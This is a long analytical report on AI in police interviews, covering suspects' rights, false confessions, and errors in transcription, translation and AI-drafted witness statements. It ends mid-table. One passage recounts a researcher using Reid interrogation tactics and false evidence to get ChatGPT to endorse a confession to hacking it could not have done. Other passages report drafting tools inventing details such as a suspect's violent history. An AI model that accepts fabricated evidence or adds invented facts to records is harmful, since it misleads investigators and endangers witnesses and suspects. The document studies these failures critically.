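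The evidence on older people is mixed. They accept misinformation more readily than young adults, according to Loftus and colleagues. But when Adam had 82 adults answer typed questions from a human interviewer about a mock crime, those over 55 recalled 63% of the details and those under 30 recalled 47%, with no significant difference in errors. The older group may have done better because typing let them work at their own pace, without an interviewer's face or tone of voice to influence them. However, the questions were not designed to mislead, and the volunteers were comfortable enough with computers to take part online. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, age made no significant difference to the number of false memories.

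Young children are more suggestible than adults, and *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* found that they made more errors about central details when a model wrote the questions. To find out whether such errors last, researchers would have to interview the same children again later without the model's questions.

Even less is known about people with cognitive impairments. Misinformation generally has more effect on people with fewer cognitive resources, but Adam screened out volunteers with impaired cognition, and the other chatbot experiments did not study them as a group. Milne and May call the effects on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities a particularly urgent unknown. Many of these people are entitled to special protection in a police interview, but there is no reliable way to identify them on an anonymous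 phone line.

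## Questioning suspects: rights, pressure and false confessions

Prosecutors may use a suspect's answers to convict them, so the law gives suspects protections that witnesses don't have. An AI agent questioning a suspect would have to provide these protections as well as ask good questions. It could also put pressure on suspects in ways that the existing rules, written for human interrogators, don't cover.

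### The rules in three legal systems

The main rules for detaining and questioning suspects in England and Wales are in the code of practice *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)*. It requires a caution even if the suspect is not in custody. In the United States, the equivalent warnings come from the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Miranda v. Arizona* and apply only to questioning in custody.

The difference matters for the driver who phones an agent after a crash and admits looking at a text message. In England, the driver would have to be cautioned before the next question about the crash. In the United States, the agent could probably continue without a warning, because someone who is free to hang up is not normally in custody.

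The 2018 version of China's Criminal Procedure Law forbids forcing anyone to prove their own guilt but also requires suspects to answer relevant questions truthfully.

| | England and Wales | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Allowed, but may harm the defence later | Allowed, and prosecutors generally can't use silence after the warning | Allowed only for irrelevant questions |
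| Lawyer | Free advice, and the lawyer may attend | May attend questioning in custody, free for those who can't pay | Available from the first interrogation, but with no right to attend it |
| Lies about evidence | May lead a court to reject the confession | Generally lawful | The law forbids gathering evidence by deceit |
| Vulnerable suspects | An independent "appropriate adult" attends | No general national requirement for a supporting adult | A parent, guardian or other adult attends for under-18s |
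| Who asks | A police officer or a civilian with designated powers | No national rule | At least two official investigators |

Confessions must also be voluntary. American judges consider all the circumstances, including the methods police used and the suspect's age, intelligence and emotional stability. But they seldom rule that psychological pressure made a confession involuntary, even when officers lied, according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of research on false confessions by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025). In England and Wales, Code C forbids oppression, and prosecutors may have to prove that a confession did not result from oppression or from anything likely to make it unreliable.

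None of the three systems seems to have a specific rule about interrogation by software. Code C allows an officer to question a detained suspect by video link, but they must be able to see and hear each other, and another officer must take charge of the suspect at the station. If the suspect objects and the custody officer can't resolve the concern, an inspector must authorise the link in writing. Rules this strict for a human officer on video leave little room for an agent to question suspects alone, though they don't stop an officer from asking questions that software suggests.

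China's two-investigator rule has a similar effect, and may be one reason Chinese designs leave officers in charge. An American police force has more freedom to experiment, but the constitutional protections would presumably still apply, because the police would be responsible for the machine's questions.

The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) set a stricter standard. They are known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, who co-chaired the international group of experts that wrote them. They are not binding law, but they draw on treaties that are. Under the principles, the aim of an interview is to establish facts, not to obtain a confession, and interviewers may not deceive people, even with partial truths. This rules out the lies American police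 may tell. A suspect's silence should also have no bearing on guilt, which conflicts with the English caution.

The principles define an interview as a conversation in which one person seeks information from another, and describe interviewing as a process "involving human beings". A literal reading excludes machines. But the group finished its work in 2021, before police could buy questioning agents, so it probably assumed that interviewers would be human rather than deciding to exclude machines.

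### Which safeguards a machine could carry out

Software can give a rights warning more reliably than an officer can, because it can play the approved words in full every time and repeat them after each break. Knowing when to give the warning is harder, because the agent must detect when an answer has turned a witness into a suspect.

It is much harder to judge whether the suspect has understood. Under Code C, if a suspect doesn't seem to understand the caution, the person who gave it should explain it in their own words. An agent could ask the suspect to explain the caution back and compare the reply with the correct meaning. But a suspect can repeat the words without realising what silence or an admission would mean for their own case. The agent's explanation may also be wrong. For example, it might simplify the English caution to "You should tell us everything now", which instructs the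 suspect to speak when they have a right to stay silent.

Even a perfect recital would offer limited protection. Kassin and colleagues conclude that the *Miranda* warnings fail to safeguard suspects, including competent adults.

Requests for a lawyer can also be hard to interpret. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too ambiguous to require investigators to stop questioning the suspect. In a 2017 Louisiana case, the transcript showed a suspect asking for "a lawyer dog". A judge called this ambiguous, although the man was evidently addressing the officer as "dawg". Speech recognition software could easily produce the same transcript.

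American law lets questioning continue when a suspect says only that "maybe" they want a lawyer, but developers could hold an AI agent to a stricter standard. They could make it pause and call a human whenever a suspect mentions a lawyer, a solicitor or, in British slang, "my brief". An unnecessary pause delays the interview by a few minutes, while a missed request may leave a suspect without advice when they most need it.

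Noticing distress is probably the hardest of these tasks. In England and Wales, the custody officer must assess whether a suspect in custody is fit to be interviewed before the interview begins, consulting health professionals if necessary. Under the Méndez Principles, interviewers should delay an interview if the person appears traumatised, exhausted or intoxicated. An agent questioning someone by phone can judge their condition only from their voice and words.

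More sensors would not necessarily help an agent detect lies. *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!* (Thomasen, 2012), an early legal analysis of robot interrogators, describes a prototype border kiosk with an animated interviewer that monitored travellers' eyes and voices for signs of lying. Kassin and colleagues report that many of the signs investigators learn to look for don't reliably indicate deception, and that people correctly judge whether someone is lying only about 54% of the time. If an agent interprets a trembling voice as a sign of lying, it may press harder when it ought to stop.

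Some vulnerable suspects show no distress. *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* lists readily agreeing with suggestions as a sign of vulnerability. If an agent tracks completeness, an interview with such a suspect will look ideal, because every question gets an answer. This tendency to agree is one reason the code requires children and vulnerable people to have an appropriate adult, whose job includes checking that the police act fairly. The code bars police employees and most police contractors from this role, so a supplier's second AI system would be a poor substitute even if it detected the problem.

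Code C normally requires eight hours of continuous rest in every 24 and a break about every two hours, and ordinary software can enforce both. But the code also requires questioning to end once the investigators have put all the relevant questions and considered the other evidence, and reasonably believe they have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. That decision requires a judgment about the whole case, which the code assigns to officers.

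### How innocent people come to confess

According to the Innocence Project, false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has overturned in the United States. In a broader US registry of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13% of the people had themselves confessed. Some innocent people confess without any pressure, often to protect the real culprit. Under interrogation, false confessions take two main forms. A compliant confessor knows they are innocent but gives in to end the questioning, sleep or go home. An internalised confessor comes to believe, at least for a while, that they may have committed the crime.

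Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dying in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the test was infallible. Because of this supposed result, which he had no way to check, he began to doubt himself, then said that it looked as though he had done it, and finally described a vivid false memory of cutting her throat. A court convicted him, but others later established his innocence.

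Much American interrogation follows the Reid technique. The investigator first interviews the suspect to judge whether they are lying. If the investigator decides they are, a nine-step interrogation begins with a firm accusation. The investigator rejects denials, presents evidence that may be false, and offers excuses that make the crime seem less serious. Eventually the investigator presses the suspect to choose between two admissions, such as killing in cold blood or killing by accident. Darrel Parker's confession to killing his wife made the technique famous, but he was innocent, according to The Intercept.

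Kassin and colleagues review experiments that show how several of these pressures work. In one, researchers accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had done. Without false evidence, 48% signed a confession, compared with 94% when someone claimed to have seen them press the key. Across many experiments, false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.34 compared with information-gathering questions. If 10% of innocent people would confess under information-gathering questions, about 33% would confess with false evidence.

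Even a bluff can lead innocent people to confess. Participants were more likely to confess to crashing the computer when the researchers said it had recorded their keystrokes but didn't say what the recording showed. Innocent people seem to expect such a record to clear them later, which makes confessing feel less dangerous.

The length of an interrogation also matters. North American investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours. Interrogations that led to proven false confessions lasted an average of 16.3 hours in cases where the duration was recorded.

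These findings don't show how often lawful interrogation leads to the conviction of an innocent person. *Recalibrating the risk of false confession wrongful convictions* (2026), co-written by Ian Adams, objects that studies of known false confessions ignore the far larger number of interrogations that produced none. Welner and co-authors argue that experiments with students and volunteers can't reproduce the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. The company that teaches the Reid technique hosts their paper, but the objection is reasonable, since admitting to a wrong keystroke has far milder consequences than admitting to murder. The experiments are stronger support for the claim that false evidence raises the risk of a false confession than for any estimate of that risk in a police station.

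### What a machine might reduce or increase

An agent doesn't get angry at repeated denials or feel pressure to get a confession before a shift ends. It might also be less committed to one theory of the crime. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, people who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder. Innocent suspects then sounded defensive, and outside listeners judged them guilty. An agent that wasn't told about the police's suspicions could avoid starting this cycle.

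But an agent needs some information about the case to be useful, and that information comes from a summary written by the police. If the prompt says that the man outside the pub "attacked the victim", the agent may treat his claim of self-defence as an excuse and try to break it down. Language models readily adopt the theory of the case they are given, as the lawyer simulations with one-sided clients showed.

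An AI agent also doesn't tire, which removes one limit on how long a suspect can be pressured. Human interrogators eventually have to stop or hand over to a colleague, but software could politely repeat the same question hundreds of times while the suspect grows tired. In one experiment, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession. A developer can prevent such prolonged questioning with a fixed time limit and a rule against repeating an answered question, as long as the agent cannot override them.

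False claims about evidence are a more serious danger. A language model that misreads the file or hallucinates footage may tell the man outside the pub that a camera filmed him with a bottle. A ban on deceit may not clearly cover this error, because nobody meant to deceive him, but he faces the same pressure as if an officer had lied. He may also assume that a police computer has access to the footage and has no reason to invent it.

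Police could also use AI to create false evidence deliberately. In one experiment, researchers showed innocent people doctored video that appeared to show them stealing money in a gambling game, and all of them confessed. In *Police and AI*, Brickey (2026) found no public reports of police using AI to deceive suspects, but argues that US states should forbid police from creating false evidence with AI before the practice starts.

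People may also tell a friendly machine more than they intend to. Thomasen reviews research suggesting that people may speak more freely to an artificial character because it seems less threatening than a person. This could help a witness give a fuller account, but a suspect might forget that the police are using the machine to question them and that the caution still applies.

### Arguments for and against machine interrogators

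Noriega (2019) makes the most direct case for machine interrogators in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Police Interrogations*, a University of Oslo master's thesis that became an article in the journal *Futures* in 2020. Noriega proposes that an artificial interrogator could make interrogations less biased, reduce racial and gender disparities in false confessions, and encourage voluntary confessions instead of coerced ones.

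This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result, and it assumes that much of the disparity arises during questioning. Black Americans are 13.6% of the US population but 53% of the first 3,200 people in the exoneration registry. Kassin and colleagues found strong evidence that police are more likely to suspect Black people in the first place. An unbiased interrogator would not correct this, because it would still question whichever people the police brought in. They found little or no research on whether Black suspects are at greater risk once questioning begins.

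Zhan and Qiu (2025), in *Risks of AI-Embedded Investigative Interrogations and Regulatory Frameworks*, are more cautious, although they consider AI in Chinese interrogations unavoidable. They discuss uses such as emotion analysis, automatic transcription and evidence review. They warn that legal data may be inadequate, algorithms may be biased or impossible to explain, and investigators may infringe suspects' rights. They want AI to remain an aid to investigators, with laws that prevent it from expanding investigative power and that protect the accused's procedural rights.

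Their article is a legal analysis, so it doesn't measure how often these harms occur or whether the proposed rules would prevent them. Keeping AI as an aid wouldn't necessarily make it harmless, either. An officer who sees "deceptive" on a screen may become as certain of guilt as a Reid-trained investigator who has noticed a suspect looking away. (The EU's AI Act classes police lie detectors and emotion recognition as high-risk.)

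An AI system can put pressure on defendants without questioning them. In China, Shanghai's 206 System predicts sentences, and prosecutors may show defendants the prediction when negotiating a guilty plea, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026). An innocent person who sees a predicted sentence of three to five years may accept an offer at the lower end. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know prosecutors are using it, so they can't advise clients on whether the prediction is sound.

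No published experiment seems to have measured how often guilty and innocent people confess when a language model interrogates them. Noriega's hopes and Zhan and Qiu's warnings therefore both rest on reasoning from human interrogators and from AI in other settings.

### A false confession from ChatGPT

In 2026, Paul Heaton, a criminal justice researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a weekend using Reid tactics to persuade ChatGPT to confess to hacking his email and sending text messages to his contacts, The Intercept reported. ChatGPT had no ability to do either. Heaton first told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, but it kept denying it.

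Heaton then lied about the evidence, claiming that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a flaw in the code that made the hacking possible. ChatGPT responded that the accusation seemed impossible but that it couldn't disprove his claims. Heaton then drafted confessions until he found wording ChatGPT would endorse. The final version attributed the finding to an OpenAI investigation and added "I accept this conclusion."

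The sequence resembles real cases in which a suspect resists threats and bargaining, gives in when presented with evidence they can't check, and accepts a statement someone else wrote. Kassin told The Intercept that if even ChatGPT can be induced to confess, without stress or fatigue, it is hard to say who isn't vulnerable. That goes too far, because ChatGPT also lacks some human defences. A person can often remember where they were and has a strong reason to avoid prison, while ChatGPT faced no punishment and tends to accept what users tell it. Heaton also reported one successful conversation and no success rate. The exercise illustrates the tactics but can't show how often they would work on people.

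Heaton also suggested an experiment with the model as interrogator. Google's AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world by playing against itself, and Heaton would like to see a model interrogate itself repeatedly to produce as many confessions as possible, true or false. He suspects it would arrive at something much like the Reid technique. That is only a guess, but training that rewards true and false confessions equally would not discourage tactics that work on innocent people.

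## How errors enter the written record and affect the case

Prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone usually read the witness's account instead of hearing it. Before the witness signs a statement, software may transcribe the spoken answers, label the speakers, translate the answers and redraft them, and each step can change the meaning. The risk is similar whether a questioning agent or an officer asked the questions. Most of the evidence about these errors comes from recordings in which all the speakers were human.

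### One answer on its way to a statement

Suppose the bystander outside the pub comes from West Yorkshire and answers, "The other lad were shoving him first. Then he shouted 'Come on, you bastard' and hit him. I didn't see a bottle." The first and last sentences help the suspect, but the shout may hurt him.

| Step | Typical error | What could happen to this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Noise covers part of the speech | A passing bus drowns out "first", and the order of events is lost |
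| Transcription | The software mishears a word or misreads dialect | "I did see a bottle" |
| Speaker labelling | One person's words go to another | The officer's "So he had a bottle?" appears as the witness's answer |
| Translation, if needed | A word becomes stronger or weaker | "Shoving" turns into "beating" |
| Drafting | The software invents, omits or rewords something | "He became verbally abusive and struck the victim. I had a clear view." |
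| Signature | Nobody notices the error | The witness signs |

The drafting example contains four errors. It removes the swearing, leaves out the shoving, invents the clear view and settles who the victim was. Calder and colleagues point out that the exact words used, including swearing, can be essential to proving an offence, and that the safety filters in language models may delete or soften them.

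Once a witness has signed a statement, everyone treats its wording as the witness's own. If the witness corrects it in court a year later, the correction can look like a change of story.

### Misheard words

Developers usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as a word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate gives every error the same weight. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) give the example of someone who says "I was at home." The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%, but only the second removes the speaker's alibi.

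Researchers tested a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, on thirteen men in their late teens and twenties from Bradford and Leicester. Each man wore a microphone at the neck in a quiet room, which recorded about five minutes of his side of a relaxed conversation. Even in these good conditions, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, where the software wrote a different word or phrase from the one spoken, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning.

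About half the substitutions produced nonsense, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester," which a reader can at least recognize as an error. Another 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense and sounded much like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that." These are more worrying because a reader couldn't have spotted them from the page. A rough calculation from the published totals gives about sixteen of them per five-minute recording, though many were harmless, such as a change of tense.

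Dialect caused some of the errors. The software transcribed one man's "I were like, just messing about" as a statement that he didn't like just messing about. It tends to produce a grammatical sentence even when the sounds don't match it, which is a problem when a witness says "the other lad were shoving him." It also transcribed names inconsistently, getting "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13 and turning "Bradford" into "Brazil" at least once. An investigator could lose a street name or a nickname this way and never know that the witness had given it.

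The software's transcripts also did not show where the recordings were unclear. The researchers could not make out 69 passages, which a careful human typist would have marked as unintelligible. The software printed words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. In one recording, it also dropped 11 seconds of clear speech, about fifty words.

The sample had no women, older people or speakers of standard southern English. In an earlier study by Harrington that did compare accents, the software performed worse for West Yorkshire speakers than for standard southern speakers. Harrington and colleagues also cite research linking errors to age and ethnicity, often because the training recordings contain too few speakers from a group. So two witnesses who give equally clear accounts may get records of different quality because of how they speak.

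Recordings made by police at incidents are even harder to transcribe. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four AI systems on 27 published body-worn camera videos from UK police forces and found word error rates of 5.7% to 13.7%. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a rate of 32.4% (157 errors in 484 words) for another system on body-worn camera audio. Background noise and people talking over one another caused many of the errors. By comparison, the best systems on a popular public ranking average about 4.4%, partly because some of its test recordings are of people reading aloud.

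None of these recordings was a formal interview. The best published figure for real police interviews seems to be the Norwegian pilot's "over 80%" accuracy, which is undefined. Accuracy should be higher in a quiet interview room than on a street, but when a witness phones an agent from the scene of a fight, the audio is more like the body-worn camera recordings.

### Words given to the wrong person

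A transcript can get every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. Suppose an officer asks, "So he had a bottle?" and the witness says, "I don't know." If the software attributes the question to the witness, the officer's suggestion appears in the record as the witness's evidence. The word error rate is still zero, because it doesn't measure who said the words.

Mustafa and Husain separately scored how well the systems labeled each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The best system failed on 27.7% of utterances and the worst on 47.6%. These figures include utterances that had no counterpart in the transcript, so not every failure attributed words to the wrong speaker. The videos came mostly from news outlets, which tend to publish more serious incidents. Two people taking turns in an interview are probably easier to tell apart,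 especially if each has a separate microphone or phone channel.

The same systems had to list the events in each video, choosing from 16 types such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events they listed had no adequate support in the recording. Another AI model made most of these judgments, although it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events. Drafting tools that use only sound don't perform this task, but tools that also use the video would add another kind of invention to the record.

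### Translation: the Bhopal complaint

In November 2026, police in the Indian city of Bhopal arrested two people after a 24-year-old Tanzanian woman said they had held her captive and that one of them had raped her. She spoke no English. A senior officer told The New Indian Express, in *Zambian man, Ugandan woman arrested in Bhopal for allegedly confining and raping* (2026), that police "used AI support to record her statement". According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe as Police Struggle to Translate Tanzanian Woman's* (2026), which cites Indian media, police used ChatGPT to translate her account into Hindi.

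Without a translation, the officers could hardly have understood the complaint, and finding a qualified interpreter might have taken days. Police can reasonably use whatever tool is available to learn that someone is in danger. But the translation also seems to have helped the police record a complaint and register a criminal case, and no report mentions an interpreter checking it.

Differences between the published accounts show why a check matters. The New Indian Express calls the man Zambian and reports that the woman came to India a couple of months earlier. Free Press Journal's *Tanzanian Woman Allegedly Sexually Assaulted, Held Captive In Bhopal After Being Lured* (2026) calls him Gambian and reports that she arrived in Bhopal about a week earlier. Both dates could be right, since she may have lived elsewhere in India first, but at least one of the nationalities is probably wrong.

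There is no evidence that ChatGPT caused this difference. An officer or a reporter could just as easily have confused two countries with similar-sounding names. The difference still matters because the police said they had informed the embassies of all three foreigners, and a wrong nationality could have led them to notify the wrong embassy.

Free Press Journal also reports that the woman submitted a written complaint in her own language, which the police then translated. If so, an interpreter can still compare the original with the Hindi translation. But if she gave part of her account aloud and nobody recorded it, the translation is the only record of that part.

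Some translation errors come from differences between languages. In Swahili, *alinipiga* can mean "he hit me" or "she hit me". Anyone translating it into English has to choose, and when a complaint accuses a man and a woman, the wrong pronoun blames the wrong person. Calder and colleagues warn that language models may choose pronouns by stereotype and that reviewers might not notice. They also note that police interpreters in the UK can hold an accreditation that no AI translator has, so a court may give an AI translation less weight.

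### Hertfordshire's statement drafter

The fullest public test of a drafting tool took place at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. The force already interviewed some domestic abuse victims by video link when the victims were not in immediate danger. Its tool, the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA), transcribed these interviews. Within minutes of a call ending, it generated a witness statement on form MG11, a domestic abuse risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer corrected the statement, and the victim read it and signed it electronically. Victims knew about the AI, and the statement included a declaration of its use.

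Walley and Glasspoole-Bird assessed version 1 for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (2025). They interviewed three officers who had used it, as well as senior officers, support staff and the developer. They also compared 14 AI statements with 8 written by officers, and studied the force's workload data. The pilot had paused by then, so the AI statements came from test transcripts or closed cases, and none had gone through the courts.

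The software comparison found these differences, all of them statistically significant:

| Average per statement | AI | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (60 to 70 is plain English) | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Letters per word | 4.62 | 4.10 |
| Grammar errors | 3.86 | 8.75 |
| Wordy passages flagged | 1.24 | 3.75 |

ADA wrote more correctly than the officers and in shorter sentences, but its longer words made the statements harder to read. A second program, which classifies texts by style, labelled ADA's statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers' and never labelled any of ADA's as conversation. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, but one draft contained the word "insidious", which the officer knew the victim had not said. A defence barrister could ask the witness to explain such a word, and then ask who wrote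 the statement.

ADA's statements also varied less than the officers' on every measure. The researchers expect such tools to produce fewer terrible statements and fewer excellent ones. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties were the most enthusiastic users, and one reported "huge" time savings. Experienced writers tended to spend longer correcting the draft.

#### Inventions, omissions and changed details

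The users' error log contains several details that the tool invented. The best known is the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", from an interview in which nobody had described the woman. Another draft gave a man a history of violence that the victim had never mentioned. A third stated that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the victim's view. Courts consider these conditions when they assess whether a witness identified the right person, so the tool probably added them because such statements usually include them. This kind of invention is harder to catch than an absurd one because it looks like thorough police work.

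Transcription caused errors too. Early drafts replaced swear words with asterisks, and one transcript contained the name of an Indian politician for no apparent reason. The developer fixed these faults quickly, but the fixes led to new ones.

Omissions were common. ADA sometimes missed points to prove in complicated cases, while including irrelevant people, such as the victim's new partner. It also presented events out of order because it grouped similar offences together. Because it worked only from sound, it left out bruises and tears unless someone mentioned them. Some officers therefore asked victims to describe their injuries, or mentioned a visible bruise and asked what had caused it. One officer reordered the questions to match the sections of the statement, which made editing quicker but meant that the statement's format shaped the interview.

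The most instructive evidence comes from two statements based on the same interview, one written by an officer and one by ADA. The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called 999. ADA wrote that he took it from her and ended the call, which sounds more deliberate. The officer also wrote that the man put his hands around her neck but "didn't squeeze", while ADA wrote that he assaulted her by "attempting to strangle" her. Strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales, so the wording could affect the charge. ADA dated the assault only to "a Sunday morning", while the officer gave the full date.

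The comparison shows that two fluent statements from one conversation can describe different acts. The officer's version was not necessarily right each time, since officers also paraphrase and forget. The evaluation doesn't reproduce the recording that could show which version was accurate.

#### More work, and a second version

With ADA, calls that led to an investigation took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork afterwards took 48 minutes longer, a total of 54 extra minutes. For calls that involved no crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. The average increase was 18.5 minutes per incident, or roughly 45 to 70 minutes per shift. This average understates the delay in investigations, where statements matter most. Only 11% of the calls needed a statement, so even a perfect drafter could have saved only limited time.

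These numbers are weak evidence of how a mature product would perform, because there were few cases, the officers were still helping to develop the software, and longer calls may reflect more careful interviewing. Several officers said they listened better because they no longer had to type. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that version 1 had not proved the concept but that the work should continue.

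By March 2025 the developer had completely revised the tool, and version 2 was ready for its first trials. Users had asked for a page where they could check the people, places and times before the software drafted anything. They had also asked for links between each point to prove and the relevant passage of the transcript. The Open University expected version 2 to produce better statements. No evaluation of it seems to be public, so the results for version 1 can't show how the current tool performs.

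### How small error rates add up

Suppose a statement has 60 sentences, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a material error, meaning one that could change somebody's decision about the case. The arithmetic is the same as for missed interview steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26

If each sentence independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a material error, about 26% of 60-sentence statements would contain at least one. In a case with ten such statements, the chance of at least one material error is about 95%. To keep material errors out of 99% of statements, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 6,000 sentences.

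The 0.5% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the rate of material errors in finished statements. For a rough comparison, the recordings from Bradford and Leicester each contained about 1,000 words, a plausible length for a 60-sentence statement, and about sixteen errors that looked right but changed the meaning. If one in fifty of those errors were material and survived into the statement, the rate would be close to 0.5%.

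As with missed steps, clustering would lower the share of affected statements. If errors always came in threes, it would be about 10%.

### A map of the risks

In March 2026, Calder and colleagues published a systematic account of how such errors can affect a case in England and Wales. They identified 15 police tasks that language models could do within five years, from answering policy questions to writing case summaries. Eight of the tasks concern interviews and statements. The paper also describes 17 risks in four categories, with 42 examples of possible impacts.

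| Category | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 7 | A translation softens a threat because the original was offensive |
| Inputs | 3 | Nobody recorded the prompts, so a court can't tell whose version of events the statement reflects |
| Evaluation | 2 | Nobody has agreed on how to test whether a summary is good enough |
| Systems engineering | 5 | The version of the tool that wrote the statement no longer exists |

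One engineering risk is tool chaining, where one tool's output becomes another's input. An officer might run an interview through a translation app and paste the result into a statement drafter, which then treats any mistranslations as the witness's words. Adding a tool to correct earlier errors doesn't always help. Calder and colleagues cite research in which language models used to tidy up transcripts left them with more errors than before, unless developers had trained the models for that task.

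The framework is a catalogue of problems reasoned from the legal process and earlier research, so it can't show how often they occur. Calder and colleagues expect omissions, inaccuracies and sensitivity to the prompt to become rarer but never to disappear, whereas they think police could solve the problem of lost tool versions with agreed rules on record-keeping.

An omission by software does less harm when nobody would otherwise have done the work. If software searches weeks of video for a person on a bicycle and misses some frames, the police are still better off than if nobody had looked. This reasoning doesn't excuse omissions in a statement drafted by software, because an officer could have written the statement instead.

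### One addition and one omission

Suppose the drafting tool makes one of two errors in the pub case. It either adds that the suspect had a bottle in his hand, or leaves out that the bystander recognised him from the gym.

| Stage | Added: "He had a bottle in his hand" | Left out: "I know him from my gym" |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | A shoving match now looks like an armed attack, and the prosecutor charges him | Nobody else can identify him reliably, and the prosecutor may drop the case |
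| Defence advice | His solicitor warns that an independent witness saw a weapon | If other evidence keeps the case going, his solicitor advises that the identification is weak |
| Plea | He pleads guilty, though he had no bottle and may have acted in self-defence | He pleads not guilty |
| Cross-examination | If he goes to trial instead, the witness denies seeing a bottle, and the barrister attacks the rest of their evidence | The witness mentions the gym, and the barrister asks why it isn't in the statement |

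The addition makes a weak case more likely to proceed, but it can also undermine a strong one. If CCTV clearly shows an unprovoked punch, an invented bottle gives the defence a reason to doubt a witness who was right about everything else. An omission can also help or harm the prosecution. If the tool leaves out the shoving, the prosecutor sees no sign of self-defence and is more likely to charge.

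Catching the addition before the witness signs doesn't entirely remove the problem. The faulty draft should still go on the list of unused material, as Calder and colleagues note, and the defence can use it to suggest that the witness first said something different.

Cross-examination could expose some of these errors, but most cases end in a guilty plea without it (73% in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, according to official figures that Calder and colleagues cite). The sentencing court may then rely on a case summary that police prepared from the statements. If the summary includes the invented bottle, the defendant may serve a longer sentence for a weapon that never existed. The same information can also be used in later assessments of how dangerous he is, and so affect decisions about his prison category or parole.

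The position in the United States is similar. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences whether prosecutors charge the suspect, whether a judge keeps them in jail before trial and what plea bargain they get. Ferguson is especially concerned about minor cases, where there is little further investigation to correct the report.

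Errors that stop a case are probably the hardest to discover. A wrongly charged defendant has a lawyer and a strong reason to look for mistakes. But when the police drop a case because the statement left something out, the victim hears only that there was not enough evidence, and nobody outside the police may ever compare the statement with the recording.

### Why copies look like corroboration

Corroboration is valuable because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two witnesses each have a one in 20 chance of wrongly reporting a bottle. If they are independent, the chance that both do so is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. But if the second account copies the first, the chance that both contain the false bottle is still one in 20, so the second account adds no corroboration.

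Drafting tools can quickly copy an error into several documents. ADA produced three documents from each transcript, so one misheard word could appear in the witness statement, the risk assessment and the handover summary. An officer may then write a case summary from the statement, and a probation officer may work from that summary. By sentencing, five documents may mention the bottle. All five go back to the same second of audio, but a reader of the file could easily take them for strong evidence, especially if each words it differently.

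Software that looks for agreement could make this worse. One of the 15 tasks in the framework is to search a set of witness statements for passages that corroborate one another. A tool that compares only the text can't tell whether two people saw the same thing or whether wording from one statement was carried into the other. A language model could also make independent accounts look like collusion. Calder and colleagues warn that it may polish two officers' separate statements until they are nearly identical.

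An error in a written statement can also change what the witness remembers. Witnesses in England and Wales are allowed to reread their statements before they testify, often many months after the event. A witness who reads about the bottle there may come to remember it, and the testimony then appears to confirm the statement even though the detail came from it. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, errors in an AI-written police report similarly impaired people's memory of an incident.

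In 2025, West Midlands Police supplied partly inaccurate intelligence that informed a decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The chief constable later wrote that a false result in it, about an earlier match against West Ham, had come from Microsoft's Copilot, as Calder and colleagues recount. The force had believed the result came from a Google search, and in the file it looked like any other piece of research.

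Investigators need to know where each claim began so that they don't count copies of it as separate evidence. In the system that Mustafa and Husain propose, every reported event carries the start and end time of the footage that should support it. A statement drafter could similarly link each sentence to the moment in the recording when the witness said it. If five mentions of a bottle all link to the same second, a prosecutor can see that they have one source and listen to it. The links would have to stay attached whenever somebody copied the text into a new document, which ordinary forms and word processors don't ensure.

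## Whether human supervision catches the errors

Police forces mostly rely on people to catch the mistakes these tools make. In the United States, officers who draft reports with AI have to read the draft and sign that it is accurate. In Boulder, Colorado, a supervisor also reviews the report, and the force planned monthly audits against body-camera footage, according to the Justice Department's COPS Office (2025). These checks all happen after the conversation has ended, which is too late for some kinds of error.

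### Before, during or after the question

A person can approve each question before the witness hears it, watch the interview and intervene when necessary, or check the record afterwards.

| Supervision | What the person can still correct | What the person can't correct |
|---|---|---|
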